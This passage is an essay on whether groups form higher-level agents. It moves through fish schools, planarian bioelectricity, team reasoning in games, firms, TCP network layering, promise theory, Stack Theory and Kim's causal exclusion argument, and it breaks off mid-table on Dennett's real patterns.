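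The fish study, *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, applied a similar idea to a group without a built-in blanket. Each simulated fish slows down in the dark, so the study inferred the direction of darker water from differences in speed between fish. In schools of 64, the estimated direction had an average score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In schools of 256, the score was 0.54, partly because a school that large covers water that darkens in different directions. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced the accuracy to almost nothing. The estimates were also overconfident in large schools. With 128 fish, the average squared error was about three times what the model's stated uncertainty implied.

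The paper also shows that, under certain conditions, a school that preferred darkness would steer by this estimate in roughly the way its model describes. The calculation assumes the preference for darkness, and whether the school optimises anything remains untested. Real golden shiners, the species the simulation is based on, individually prefer dim water. So although the school may have an estimate of direction that no single fish has, that estimate serves a goal each fish already has.

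## Whether the whole represents its parts

A whole with no self-model, such as the simulated school of fish, trivially doesn't represent itself as made of parts. The same is true of a thermostat, so on this reading the claim can't help anyone recognise a superagent.

The claim that a whole doesn't represent its parts is more informative if the whole has a self-model that leaves them out, or if the parts lose track of which information belongs to which of them. These conditions are easy to confuse, but the second can hold without the first. Suppose four housemates keep their grocery money in a jar. Once the money is mixed, nobody can tell whose money paid for the milk, but the household still has a list of its four members on the fridge.

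### A flatworm's picture of itself

The best candidate for a self-model without parts comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow a complete body from a fragment. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) describes experiments on what determines the body a fragment grows. Every cell keeps a voltage across its membrane, and in a normal planarian the cells at the head end are depolarised, meaning their voltage is weaker. Researchers depolarised both ends of some worms with treatments that target ion channels, the pores that set the voltage. These worms still had one head and normal gene activity, but when the researchers cut out the middle of such a worm, the middle piece grew a head at each end. Its fragments kept producing two-headed worms through further rounds of cutting in plain water, although their genes had not changed, until another electrical treatment reversed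 the effect.

Levin concludes that the voltage pattern stores a description of what a correct worm looks like. The description can differ from the worm's present body, since a one-headed worm can carry the two-headed pattern. He lists such patterns under self-modelling in a table that matches ideas from psychology with processes of growth.

If this is a self-model, it indicates where the heads go but not which cells will build them. The kidney tubules of newts suggest something similar. In cross-section, eight to ten cells normally surround the central channel. When researchers made the cells larger, it took fewer of them to form a channel of the normal width, and when the cells were huge, a single cell bent around on itself to form the channel. Whatever sets the target seems to fix the channel's width but not the number of cells.

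The experiments show that a brief electrical change can have a lasting effect on what grows after an injury. Calling the pattern a memory or a self-model is an interpretation, because something can determine a later shape without representing it, as a jelly mould does. Levin's defence is close to Dennett's. He would use mental terms wherever they help researchers predict and control a system, and he credits this approach with the discovery that a worm's head number can be reprogrammed. That is a reasonable basis for using the word "memory", but a weaker one for saying that the worm has a picture of *itself*, because the same experiment would make sense if the pattern were only a set of building instructions.

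### Signals that carry no name

Levin's account of how cells become an organism focuses mostly on gap junctions, which are channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. Many chemical signals instead reach a cell at receptors on its surface, so the cell can treat them as coming from outside. A signal that passes through a gap junction has, in Levin's phrase, "no metadata" to show where it came from. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell and the calcium passes into its neighbour, the neighbour then carries the trace of an injury it never suffered. Levin calls this a false memory for the neighbour but a true memory for the tissue, and describes the result as a partial "mind meld".

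Levin (2019) thinks that joining together helps cells pursue larger goals. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* defines a self by the scale of its goals, meaning the most distant events in space and time that it can measure and tries to affect. A tick responds to what is next to it, a dog can't care about what will happen in two weeks, and some people worry about the fate of the sun. A single cell measures conditions at its surface, compares them with what it needs, and acts to reduce the difference. Cells that have joined together can measure conditions across a whole tissue, compare them with a stored pattern, and respond by building an organ. A single cell may react to the wrong acidity, but if a surgeon moves a salamander limb to a new position, the limb's cells will change the number of fingers to suit that position.

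On this view, cells in a body are as selfish as bacteria, but they serve a larger self. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* makes the same point and adds that properly coupled cells can't hide information from one another. Cancer reverses this, because cells that become disconnected from their neighbours treat the rest of the body as their environment. Cancer cells may kill the body, and themselves, within a year, whereas healthy cells help to maintain it for decades.

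The account predicts that electrical changes alone can start or stop cancer. Researchers made pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like spreading melanoma by depolarising a particular group of cells. Chance determined which tadpoles were affected, but within one animal either all the pigment cells changed or none did. In other experiments, researchers stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours by strengthening the cells' voltage. Levin also cites slime moulds, which can learn to cross a salty bridge to get a reward. They store the memory by absorbing the salt, which carries no mark of the slime mould that absorbed it, and a trained slime mould can pass the memory on by fusing with an untrained one.

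These results support the idea that electrical signals coordinate cells, but they give less support to the idea that cells become one agent *because* they can't tell whose signals are whose. The tadpole experiments changed the cells' voltage, which affects gene activity as well as gap junctions. A cell that receives a neighbour's calcium might also be able to tell that the injury was elsewhere, because its own membrane isn't torn. And bacteria in a film use electrical waves that travel outside the cells to share nutrients. If Levin is right that cells can recognise signals from outside, the bacteria achieve a goal as a group without losing track of where their signals come from, as a firm does when its employees sign their memos.

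Levin presents the account as a hypothesis about one way many selves can become one, and regards only part of it as tested. He says researchers can explore the electrical mechanism without accepting his broader view of minds. He also thinks the parts should still keep track of some things. If cells shared all their signals, the result would be a "homogenous soup", without the separate modules that let a body do different things in different places. Each cell keeps a self of its own only because it limits what passes in from its neighbours.

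Even if the cells do confuse their memories, this doesn't show what the organism represents. The organism could have a complete register of its cells while no cell had a record of where its calcium came from, like the household with its list on the fridge. Levin remarks that in advanced agents the limit of a system's concerns is also the boundary of its self-model. This describes how far the self-model extends, but not how much detail it contains about the system's parts.

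The parts may also be ignorant of the whole. When a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, the cells in its paw have touched the lever and the cells in its gut have received the food, but no cell has done both. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* concludes from this example that minds pursue goals unknown to their parts, and *Self-Improvising Memory* suggests testing whether memories of this kind make the whole more coherent. People in organisations can be in a similar position. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* argues that people inside a large institution often find its goals hard to reach and nearly impossible to revise. But Kira's university may know her job title, salary and next appraisal date even though she can't influence it.

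### "What should we do?"

In human groups, the members are often the ones who represent the whole. The clearest account of this is the theory of team reasoning, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed in different versions. Its standard example, Hi-Lo, is the game that kept two agents with identical goals from passing the causal test. Two players who can't communicate each choose "high" or "low". In Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, the payoffs are:

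| | Player 2: high | Player 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: high | 2 each | 0 each |
| Player 1: low | 0 each | 1 each |

Almost everyone chooses high, and it seems absurd to do anything else. But standard game theory can't explain why. In the theory, each player chooses the best reply to what she expects the other to do. If Ann thinks Bob will choose high with probability $p$, high is worth $2p$ to her and low is worth $1-p$, so she should choose high only if $p$ is more than ⅓. To estimate $p$, she has to work out what Bob expects of her, and he is in the same position. The theory therefore allows both to expect low and choose it.

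Ann can't justify choosing high by assuming that Bob is equally likely to choose either option. On that assumption, high would be worth 1 to her and low ½. But if this argument were sound, Bob could follow it too and would certainly choose high, which contradicts the assumption. Caring about each other doesn't help either, because their payoffs are always equal, so any weighted average of the two gives the same table.

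Team reasoning replaces the question "What should I do?" with "What should *we* do?" The answer is that we should both choose high, since no other pair of choices gives us as much. Each player then does her part. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the steps of this reasoning from Ann's point of view:

1. She is a member of the group.
2. It is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with it.
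3. It is common knowledge that every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge that one combination of actions achieves this.

She concludes that she should do her part of that combination. In this theory, identifying with a group means thinking of it as a single unit that pursues a single objective.

So Ann and Bob each represent the pair as one agent with parts. The pair doesn't need a self-model of its own, and one could exist only in their two heads. The solution is a pair of actions, so Ann has to know which action is hers. If she represented the pair only as an undivided agent that wanted 2, she would know what it wanted but not what she should do. This is easy to miss in Hi-Lo because both actions are the same, but it is obvious when two people carry a piano downstairs and one of them has to walk backwards.

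The members may also need to represent how reliable the parts are. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In one of Gold and Sugden's versions, each gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other 0. Let the team's payoff be the average, which is 8, 6 and 5 in the three cases. Bacharach thought that whether someone sees such a game as a problem "for us" depends on how it strikes her, as a drawing may strike her as a duck or a rabbit. Suppose each player sees it that way with probability $\omega$ and otherwise defects. If those who do see it that way cooperate, the team expects

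$$8\omega^2+10\,\omega(1-\omega)+6(1-\omega)^2=6-2\omega+4\omega^2$$

This is more than the 6 they would get from universal defection only if $\omega$ is greater than ½. A team reasoner who thinks most people pursue their own interests should therefore defect, because defecting is better for the team.

Sugden sets stricter conditions for team reasoning. His players reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, and only if everyone stands to gain. In his later work, asking "What should we do?" no longer singles out high in Hi-Lo, because he also counts a convention of choosing low as a possible solution. Both players still do better under that convention than they could guarantee themselves alone.

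The popularity of high doesn't prove that people reason as a team. Someone who expects the other player to choose at random will also choose high, as will someone who expects to face that kind of player, and so on. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) compared the two explanations in games where their predictions sometimes differ. It found that team reasoning was more likely when the best outcome for the group also gave the players more equal payoffs than the alternatives. People seem able to reason as a team, but they don't always do it.

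The members' picture of a whole may even help to create it. *Self-representing Aggregate Subjects*, a lecture on shared agency, compares joint action to a game of make-believe. Small children can decide that Teddy wants to go to the park and then take him there. Similarly, Lucina and Charlie can each imagine an agent called Lucina-and-Charlie, ascribe to it the intention of finishing a task, and do what it would need each of them to do. Something still has to ensure that they imagine the same agent. The lecture quotes Pettit's view that, among agents who represent themselves in this way, the perspective helps to generate the patterns it describes, which would mean that some superagents exist partly because their members know that they are members.

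### Firms and people

A firm has a more explicit model of its parts in its payroll and organisation chart, and often a forecast of how many people will leave next year. These records count as the firm's own model if the firm as a whole acts on them, even though the personnel department keeps them. Similarly, we say that a person knows where her hand is, even though that knowledge depends on particular regions of her brain. If the forecast shows that too many engineers will leave, and the board responds by offering them shares, the firm has used a model of its members to change what they want.

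Jan Kulveit would also like a theory of what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. A superagent could benefit its subagents by accident, but kindness requires some idea of who they are. In the same dialogue, Claude brought up Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person's inner parts as subagents and encourages the self to lead them with compassion. Whether or not the therapy works, patients remain agents while they try to pay attention to their parts.

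People are a harder case because most know they consist of cells but don't feel as if they do. Levin observes that an adult's primary experience is of one coherent self in control from the top. People learn about cells from textbooks and microscopes, and they don't use that knowledge to raise an arm. One could therefore claim only that the self-model a whole uses in everyday action leaves out its parts. This fits a person quite well, but it doesn't fit a firm, which acts mostly by instructing particular employees. It isn't always true of people either, since a patient who agrees to chemotherapy because it kills dividing cells is acting on a model of her own parts.

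### When it pays to ignore the parts

Ignorance of its parts therefore can't define a superagent, because that would exclude firms and any person who learns about their own parts at a hospital. The usual definitions don't require such ignorance. List and Pettit require a group agent to represent its surroundings, have motives, and act when its surroundings don't match those motives, but they set no rule about whether it represents its members.

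Some wholes do represent their parts in simplified form, plausibly because keeping track of detail takes effort. A company of four thousand people contains almost eight million pairs of colleagues, any of whom may be friends or enemies. No board could keep track of them all, and to decide whether to open a second factory it needs little more than the headcount, the wage bill and a list of skills. Leaving out the rest saves effort without making the decision much worse. An outsider who treats the company as one agent can leave out detail for the same reason, but her simplification isn't evidence of how the company represents itself.

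How much detail a whole should keep about its parts depends on what the parts might do. Levin argues that a cell can't gain by cheating a neighbour to which it is coupled, because the effects come straight back to it. If so, a body has little reason to keep track of individual cells as long as the coupling holds. The body doesn't rely entirely on coupling, since the immune system destroys some cells that turn cancerous. Employees, by contrast, can resign, take bribes or go on strike, so a firm that ignored them would soon be in trouble. Its board may see only a headcount in a quiet year, but it will want detailed information about each shop steward in the week before a strike vote.

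## The comparison with network and computing layers

A board that sees only a headcount can still run a company, and computer networks rely on a similar arrangement.

### One transfer

Suppose a program sends 3,000 bytes to a program on another computer. Both computers use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), a set of rules for sending data reliably over the internet. TCP software on the sending computer numbers the bytes, divides them into three segments of 1,000, and passes them to a lower layer, the Internet Protocol (IP). IP carries each segment separately and doesn't guarantee that it will arrive.

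1. The first segment (bytes 1 to 1000) arrives. The receiving computer sends back the acknowledgment number 1001, which means that it has everything before byte 1001 and expects that byte next.
2. The second segment (bytes 1001 to 2000) is lost on the way.
3. The third segment (bytes 2001 to 3000) arrives. The receiving computer stores it but sends 1001 again, because an acknowledgment covers only an unbroken run of bytes.
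4. The sending computer, which still has no acknowledgment for the second segment, sends it again.
5. The second segment fills the gap. The receiving computer sends 3001 and passes the remaining 2,000 bytes to the program in order.

After a wait, the receiving program reads 3,000 bytes in the right order and gets no report of the loss. A sender normally resends a segment early if it gets three duplicate acknowledgments, but here it gets only one. In an example from the IETF, which publishes internet standards, losing one of three segments produces at most two duplicates. With too few duplicates, the sender has to wait for a timer, which runs for at least a second. *The RACK-TLP Loss Detection Algorithm for TCP* describes a newer method that sends a probe packet to prompt an acknowledgment sooner.

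Three things make TCP a layer. It has an interface through which programs write and read bytes. It guarantees a service, which Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard, describes as a reliable, in-order stream of bytes. Engineers can also replace whatever lies beneath the interface, such as a cable or the method of detecting losses, without rewriting the programs above it. Early designs combined TCP with what is now IP, and Eddy notes that separating them allowed other protocols to use IP too.

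### How a layer leaks

A layer leaks when a detail it is supposed to hide affects the layers above. TCP leaks over radio links because of how it controls its speed. A router discards some packets when too many arrive at once. If every sender kept transmitting at full speed, the congestion would continue, so TCP senders slow down after a loss. *RFC 2001* (Stevens, 1997) states that this rule assumes damage causes the loss of much less than 1% of packets, so a missing packet is a sign of congestion.

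Radio interference can damage far more packets than that. The best response to damage is to resend the packet and carry on at the same speed, but a TCP sender can't reliably tell a damaged packet from a discarded one. *End-to-end Performance Implications of Links with Errors* (Dawkins, Montenegro and colleagues, 2001) explains that after three duplicate acknowledgments, the sender halves its window, the amount of data it allows in transit, and then adds back one segment per round trip. A sender whose window drops from 40 segments to 20 needs 20 round trips to recover. It transmits about 600 segments in that time, so if the link damages 1% of them, about six more losses can be expected before the window gets back to 40.

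Dawkins and colleagues give an approximate formula for the resulting speed $T$, in bytes per second, under a version of TCP called Reno:

$$T=\frac{s}{R\sqrt{2p/3}+t\cdot 3\sqrt{3p/8}\cdot p\,(1+32p^2)}$$

Here $s$ is the packet size in bytes, $R$ the round-trip time, $t$ the time the sender waits before it gives up on an acknowledgment, and $p$ the proportion of packets lost. With packets of 1,000 bytes, a round trip of 0.1 seconds and a wait of 1 second, a link that can carry a million bytes per second performs as follows:

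| Packets lost | Speed from the formula (bytes per second) | Share of the link used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,222,000 | all of it |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | 25,000 | 2.5% |

In the second row, the link delivers 99% of packets, but the sender uses only a tenth of the link's capacity. Sending this slowly is still a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Dawkins and colleagues point out that avoiding congestion has to come first, because congestion slows everyone on a path, whereas damage affects only the connection where it occurs.

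Katz (1996) and three co-authors compared three ways to handle losses on a radio link: improving how the sender recovers from them, having the link repair its own losses, and splitting the connection at a device between the sender and the link. A device in the middle that understands TCP can help, but Dawkins and colleagues warn that it adds another point of failure and can prevent some kinds of encryption. Much of the benefit of layering is that equipment in the middle doesn't need to understand the layers above.

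A superagent with too simple a picture of its parts could make the same mistake. Suppose a head office knows only how many of a branch's deliveries are late, and responds to delays by sending the branch fewer orders. This helps if the staff are overloaded, but not if the branch's van keeps breaking down. The head office could avoid the mistake without a full model of the branch if it also knew whether the workload or the van was causing the delays. Ignoring details about its parts therefore harms a superagent when it can't distinguish between faults that need different responses.

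### Superagents in promise theory

Mark Burgess's promise theory describes networked systems by the promises their components make. In this theory, an agent is anything an observer attributes intentions to, whether or not it can think. One agent influences another only if the first promises something and the second promises to accept it. Promises can fail, as when a car park promises ten spaces to twenty employees and they all turn up.

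Burgess (2018), in *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, extends the theory to groups. A superagent consists of a set of agents $A_i$, the interior promises they make to one another, and the exterior promises that connect them to outsiders:

$$A_{\text{super}}=\langle\{A_i\},\ \Pi^{\text{int}},\ \Pi^{\text{ext}}\rangle$$

Suppose two bakers each promise bread to a café, a pastry cook promises it cakes, and an assistant promises flour to one of the bakers. If we draw a boundary around these four people, the promise of flour is interior and the other promises are exterior. A café owner who treats the bakery as one agent sees a single promise of bread and cakes. Burgess calls this coarse-graining, or replacing many small agents with fewer, larger ones. It removes the interior promises and merges similar exterior ones, which loses the directory of who promised what. Unlike the causal abstraction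 used earlier to test for collective agents, coarse-graining doesn't require the simpler description to make the right predictions.

So far this resembles a network layer, but Burgess doesn't require a superagent to hide its parts. It can share its directory with outsiders, so a bakery that lists its staff on its website is as much a superagent as one that gives only a telephone number. The members don't have to share beliefs or even a language, although a mixture of languages limits what they can promise one another.

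A superagent can also make promises that none of its members could keep alone. For example, a troop leader can promise that the troop will surround a house, which no single soldier could do. Burgess calls such promises irreducible. They still depend on the members, since the troop has to coordinate smaller promises about who will stand where.

Burgess lets the observer decide where to draw the boundary around a group of agents. He says agents might be grouped because they belong to the same organisation, all cooperate with one another, or depend on one another in a chain. His formal definition also requires some promises between agents inside the boundary, which would exclude two shoppers who have never met, but he says that in principle an observer could draw a line around any collection of agents. His example of a radio shows why this is convenient. A listener can correctly treat the radio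 as one thing that promises to play music, while a repair engineer can correctly treat it as a collection of resistors and transistors.

The same freedom makes the theory a poor test of whether a group is an agent. It lets us describe a superagent once we have chosen one, but gives little help in choosing. It also uses the word "agent" so loosely that it covers a resistor, which makes a promise only in the sense that an engineer relies on it.

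### Does a layer limit the layers above it?

Michael Timothy Bennett's Stack Theory uses layers to compare computers with organisms, armies and economies. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024, revised January 2026) separates three ideas often conflated under the word "level". Abstraction is the relation between a layer and the layer that implements it. Distribution is how work is spread within a layer. Delegation is how far down the stack the power to adapt extends. A job that runs on fifty processors is distributed but not delegated, because the processors only carry out instructions.

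His main theorem concerns how much freedom one layer leaves to the next. In the theory, a layer has a vocabulary, which is a finite list of conditions it can impose on the world. A policy $\pi$ is a set of conditions that the layer commits to. The policy's extension, $\mathrm{Ext}(\pi)$, contains every consistent set of conditions that includes the policy, so it lists the ways in which the layer could still add to its commitments. Bennett calls a policy weak if it leaves many such options open. The options that one layer leaves open become the vocabulary of the next layer up, and a vocabulary of $n$ items has at most $2^n$ combinations. This gives the theorem, which he calls the Law of the Stack:

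$$\epsilon_{i+1}+|O_{i+1}|\ \le\ 2^{|\mathrm{Ext}(\pi_i)|}$$

On the left, $|O_{i+1}|$ is the number of correct outputs for the upper layer's task, and $\epsilon_{i+1}$ is the layer's utility, which is Bennett's measure of adaptability. Their sum is the number of options that the weakest correct policy leaves open.

For example, suppose a shop's branch can make two commitments, to open on Saturdays and to deliver. If it has made neither, it has four options: neither, Saturday opening only, delivery only, or both.

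| Branch's policy | Options left open | Limit on the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 4 | 16 |
| Always open on Saturdays | 2 | 4 |
| Always open on Saturdays and always deliver | 1 | 2 |

Bennett concludes from the theorem that a higher layer can become more adaptable only if the layer below becomes less constrained. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion follows only if the higher layer has already reached its limit. For example, if the limit is 16 and the higher layer's best policy leaves five options open, that layer can become more adaptable without any change below.

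The theorem also doesn't show that lower layers have to adapt. It favours a permissive lower layer, which can be completely fixed. A processor's instruction set, for example, normally stays the same for the processor's life, yet it lets programmers write almost any program. Bennett argues for adaptation separately, comparing a fixed layer to a window that can't move. The radio link is a good example, since no change to the program above would let Reno distinguish damage from congestion. He also cites armies that let the units closest to events depart from detailed orders, but he describes such examples as thought experiments rather than proof.

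In Bennett's account, each part has a set of policies that work for it, and the parts form a whole with a collective identity if at least one policy belongs to all the sets. Suppose three musicians want to rehearse. Ann is free Monday to Wednesday, Bob Tuesday to Thursday, and Carol Wednesday to Friday, so they can all meet on Wednesday. If a manager forbids Bob to rehearse on Wednesdays, the three have no day in common. Ann and Bob can still meet on Tuesday, or Bob and Carol on Thursday, so the trio may split.

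Bennett compares this kind of split to cancer, but only as an analogy. Michael Levin's account of cancer emphasises cells that lose contact with their neighbours, whereas in Bennett's model overly tight constraints cause the split. The parts do not need to agree about how the world is in either case. The musicians need compatible schedules, but they could be wrong about one another's reasons for choosing Wednesday.

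### Where the comparison breaks down

TCP is a service that a program uses, not a part of the program, whereas employees are part of a firm. A network layer therefore hides details from its *user*, while the original claim was that a superagent has no picture of *its own* parts. The receiving program in the transfer has no record of the lost segment, but the segment was never part of the program. Bennett makes a related point about scale, that moving from organs to cells leads to smaller parts, but moving from a Python program to the machine code beneath it leads to another description of what the same processor is doing.

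Engineers also designed the network's layers and published what each one has to do, so anyone can check whether a layer provides its service. Nobody wrote a specification for the interface between an ant and its colony, so a biologist has to work out from the ants' behaviour where the interface is and what the colony can rely on. Firms fall in between, because an employment contract lists some of an employee's duties but can't cover all of them.

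Network components also differ from agents in that they have no aims. A router discards a packet without trying to gain anything by it. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts a process, which executes a program, with an agent, which pursues a goal. An operating system can just schedule processes. Foster argues that systems made of agents also need negotiation, and contracts as well as protocols, because nobody has specified in advance what the agents will do.

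A lower network layer does not model the layers above it. IP can deliver a packet without any information about the program that will read the contents. Employees, by contrast, know a good deal about their firm, including what its managers look at. If a sales team knows that the board sees only monthly totals, it can mislead the board by delaying a sale from a good month to a bad one. Subagents can also bargain over the firm's policy, refuse to carry it out, or get one of their own onto the board. The figures that reach decision-makers may come from people with an interest in the decision.

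Networks face a similar problem once we include the people who use them. Someone could alter the TCP software on their own computer so that it never slowed down after packet loss. They would gain speed at the expense of everyone else on a congested path, and if enough people did this, the network would stop working well for anyone. The comparison with layers therefore fits best where the parts have no reason to interfere. It supports the idea that a whole can work well with a simple picture of its parts, but it gives no reason to think that this simplicity produces an agent.

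### Transistors are not agents

Computers also provide an objection to the idea that agents are made of agents. Richard Ngo often gives animals as an example, because their cells can count as subagents. According to the objection, animals have cells for a reason unrelated to agency. If a cell doubles in diameter, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each unit of volume has half as much surface for taking in nutrients and removing waste. A large animal must therefore be made of many small cells. Computer engineers don't face this constraint in the same way. They build many levels of organisation out of transistors, which aren't agents, and agency may first appear at the top, when a company trains a language model on a whole cluster of machines.

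Ngo chose not to respond to the examples from biology and machine learning, because he thought the two sides' intuitions differed too much to settle the matter in writing. But the smallest parts in his own theory are barely agents, such as the subagent that spends a second trying to pick up a cup. Burgess also proposes a lowest level, where an agent promises only its name. Any theory that divides agents into smaller agents must eventually reach some that it can't divide further, and the objection is that in a computer this may be true of the very first agent.

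A transistor isn't a subagent by Kulveit's standard, because an engineer can predict it from its voltages and gains nothing by adding that it wants to switch on. Calling it an agent in Burgess's sense would save the claim only by weakening the meaning of "agent". Bennett agrees that computer hardware is passive, and regards this as a reason why today's AI systems adapt less efficiently than organisms. He also traces a processor's instruction set back to the engineers whose behaviour produced it, but those engineers are not parts of the machine.

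If we accept that some AI systems running on ordinary hardware are agents, the objection shows that not every agent is made of agents. Many agents may still be made of agents, and a language model may have subagents. Agency could also be missing from a middle level. Scott Garrabrant has observed that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a cell does, although a kidney is made of cells and is part of an animal.

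The hierarchy can continue above the first agent. According to Foster, a language model that only turns prompts into responses isn't an agent, but it becomes part of one when engineers place it in a lasting loop that perceives, reasons and acts. Several such agents can work together on a task, and the earlier tests for collective agency apply to them as they would to a committee. Transistors have no beliefs, however, so the first agent's beliefs can't come from beliefs that its transistors share.

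## Whether a higher layer explains anything of its own

Someone who knew enough about every employee could perhaps predict what a firm would do without thinking about the firm. If so, it is unclear what the higher layer explains.

Suppose a furniture maker raises its prices whenever timber becomes more expensive. The manager on duty, who may be Ann, Bob or Carol, has to sign the order. The price of timber jumps while Ann is on duty, so she signs and the price of furniture goes up. If she had been ill, Bob or Carol would have signed the same order. We can say that furniture prices rose because the firm decided to raise them or because Ann signed. The question is whether the first explanation adds anything to the second.

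### Weak and strong emergence

Wilson's *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) describes emergence as combining dependence with autonomy. An emergent whole depends on its parts at every moment, but it is distinct from them and has effects of its own. Philosophers disagree about how much autonomy emergence requires.

A feature of a whole is weakly emergent, in the philosopher Mark Bedau's sense, if it follows from facts about the parts and their interactions but we can derive it only by simulating them step by step. For example, whether the furniture maker's new prices will start a price war may follow from the habits of every manager and customer in the trade, but there is probably no formula for predicting it. A feature is strongly emergent if it doesn't follow from such facts, so even someone with unlimited knowledge and computing power couldn't derive it from them. The furniture maker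 would have a strongly emergent power if Ann's hand moved in a way that no facts about Ann, her colleagues and their surroundings could explain.

Nobody has found a firm that shows strong emergence. The simulated flocks, schools of fish and voting countries couldn't have provided evidence of it, because a computer used rules for the individual members to work out everything those groups did.

The claim that a higher layer explains something of its own doesn't require strong emergence, but weak emergence isn't enough to support it. We may need a simulation to predict how a crowd will swirl as it leaves a stadium, but that only shows that the prediction is hard, not that the crowd explains anything. *Emergence as the conversion of information* describes a "null hypothesis" of reductionism, according to which higher-level descriptions are useful only because our computing power is limited. To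 refute this hypothesis without appealing to strong emergence, we need cases where someone could derive an event from the parts without explaining it. Such cases seem possible, because a derivation can show that the labels changed without showing what the change depended on.

### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that this middle position is unstable. His subject was the mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains, most philosophers have given up immaterial minds but still ask how a mental property could be relevant to what a body does. Kim's target, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, was the view that an action has a sufficient physical cause and also a distinct mental cause that depends on the physical one. If we put employees in the place of the brain, we get an argument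 about firms:

1. The firm's decision is not the same thing as what its employees did.
2. The firm's decision caused the new price labels.
3. What the employees did was sufficient to cause the new price labels.
4. No event has two distinct sufficient causes at the same time, except in cases like that of two stones that hit a window together, each hard enough to break it.
5. The price labels are not a case like the two stones.

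These statements can't all be true. Ann's signature and the work of the people who printed the labels were enough to produce the result, so there was nothing left for the firm's decision to cause. Someone who reasons as Kim did will give up one of the first two statements and conclude either that the decision just is what the employees did or that it caused nothing. In both cases the firm explains nothing beyond what its employees' actions already explain.

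Kim's original argument assumes that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The claim that the employees' acts were sufficient for the new labels is easier to doubt, because a flood or a broken printer could have prevented the labels whatever the employees did. But a defender of the argument can add the printer and the weather to the list of causes without mentioning the firm.

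The same argument can be made about the employees. If Ann's signature makes the firm's decision redundant, then the activity of her brain cells makes her signature redundant, and the molecules in those cells make the cells redundant. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) describes the worry that all causal power would "drain away" to the lowest level. So someone who thinks that people cause things but firms don't needs to answer Kim's argument in the case of people, and that answer may work for firms too.

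### What the price rise depended on

Jerry Fodor defended higher-level sciences in 1974 by pointing out that their categories don't match those of physics. People can pay with coins, notes or cheques, and these have no interesting physical property in common. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The furniture maker's decision is multiply realisable because Ann, Bob or Carol can sign, and the firm could switch to an electronic form without changing its pricing policy.

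This supports the claim that the decision is different from Ann's signature, but it doesn't refute the exclusion argument. Only Ann signed on that Monday, and Kim could say that her signature was the whole cause of what followed. Kim also doubted that a category with very different members could be much use to science. He compared such categories to jade, a name that covers two different minerals, so that we learn little about one by testing the other. The comparison doesn't seem to fit the firm, because the three signatures have something important in common, which is that the staff treat each of them as an order.

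Stephen Yablo replied in 1992 that causes should be proportional to their effects. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and we show it a scarlet tile. The tile's being scarlet was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked too, so it's better to say the pigeon pecked because the tile was red. The two colours don't compete, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Similarly, Ann's signing is one way for the firm to order a price rise. "The firm ordered a price rise" gives about the right amount of detail to explain the labels. "Ann signed" is too specific, because the labels didn't depend on who signed, and "the firm did something" is too vague, because it would also be true if the firm had only repainted its offices.

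Christian List and Peter Menzies made a related idea precise in 2009. On their account, a cause makes a difference to an effect if the effect happens when the cause does and doesn't happen when the cause doesn't, in situations as close as possible to the actual one.

| Situation | Does Ann sign? | Does the firm order a rise? | Do prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | yes | yes |
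| Ann is ill and Bob signs | no | yes | yes |
| Timber stays cheap | no | no | no |

The prices match the firm's order in every row, but they don't match Ann's signature. If a colleague would have signed had Ann not done so, the firm's order makes a difference to prices and her signature doesn't. List and Menzies concluded that exclusion can work in the opposite direction to the one Kim described. If a higher-level cause would still have had its effect had it come about slightly differently, the lower-level event behind it doesn't make a difference to that effect.

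The result depends on the firm. If Bob and Carol would both have refused to sign, prices would have risen only because Ann was on duty, and her signature would have made a difference too. A researcher can check this by looking at what happens when Ann is away.

This reply has two weaknesses. First, it changes the meaning of "cause", since Kim thought of a cause as something that produces its effect. Ann's hand moved the pen, and the firm had no separate means of moving it. Anyone who insists on Kim's meaning can accept the table and still deny that the firm caused anything. Second, "Ann, Bob or Carol signed" also matches the prices in every row, and it mentions only individuals. An individualist can therefore find a difference-maker among the employees, but only by listing every person who might have signed.

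### Compression and error

The list of possible signatories is short here, but it could run to hundreds of names in a large company. Dennett (1991) gives a way to judge what we gain by replacing such a list with a single statement about the firm. His earlier account of the intentional stance had left unclear whether beliefs are real or just convenient. In *Real Patterns*, he argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item.

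His illustration was a set of pictures, each made of 900 dots. A computer drew the same alternating black and white blocks in every picture and then changed some of the dots at random. Someone could send a picture to a friend by listing all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the blocks and then correcting the errors. With an ideal code, the corrections take about this much space:

| Chance that each dot is wrong | Bits needed for the corrections |
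|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

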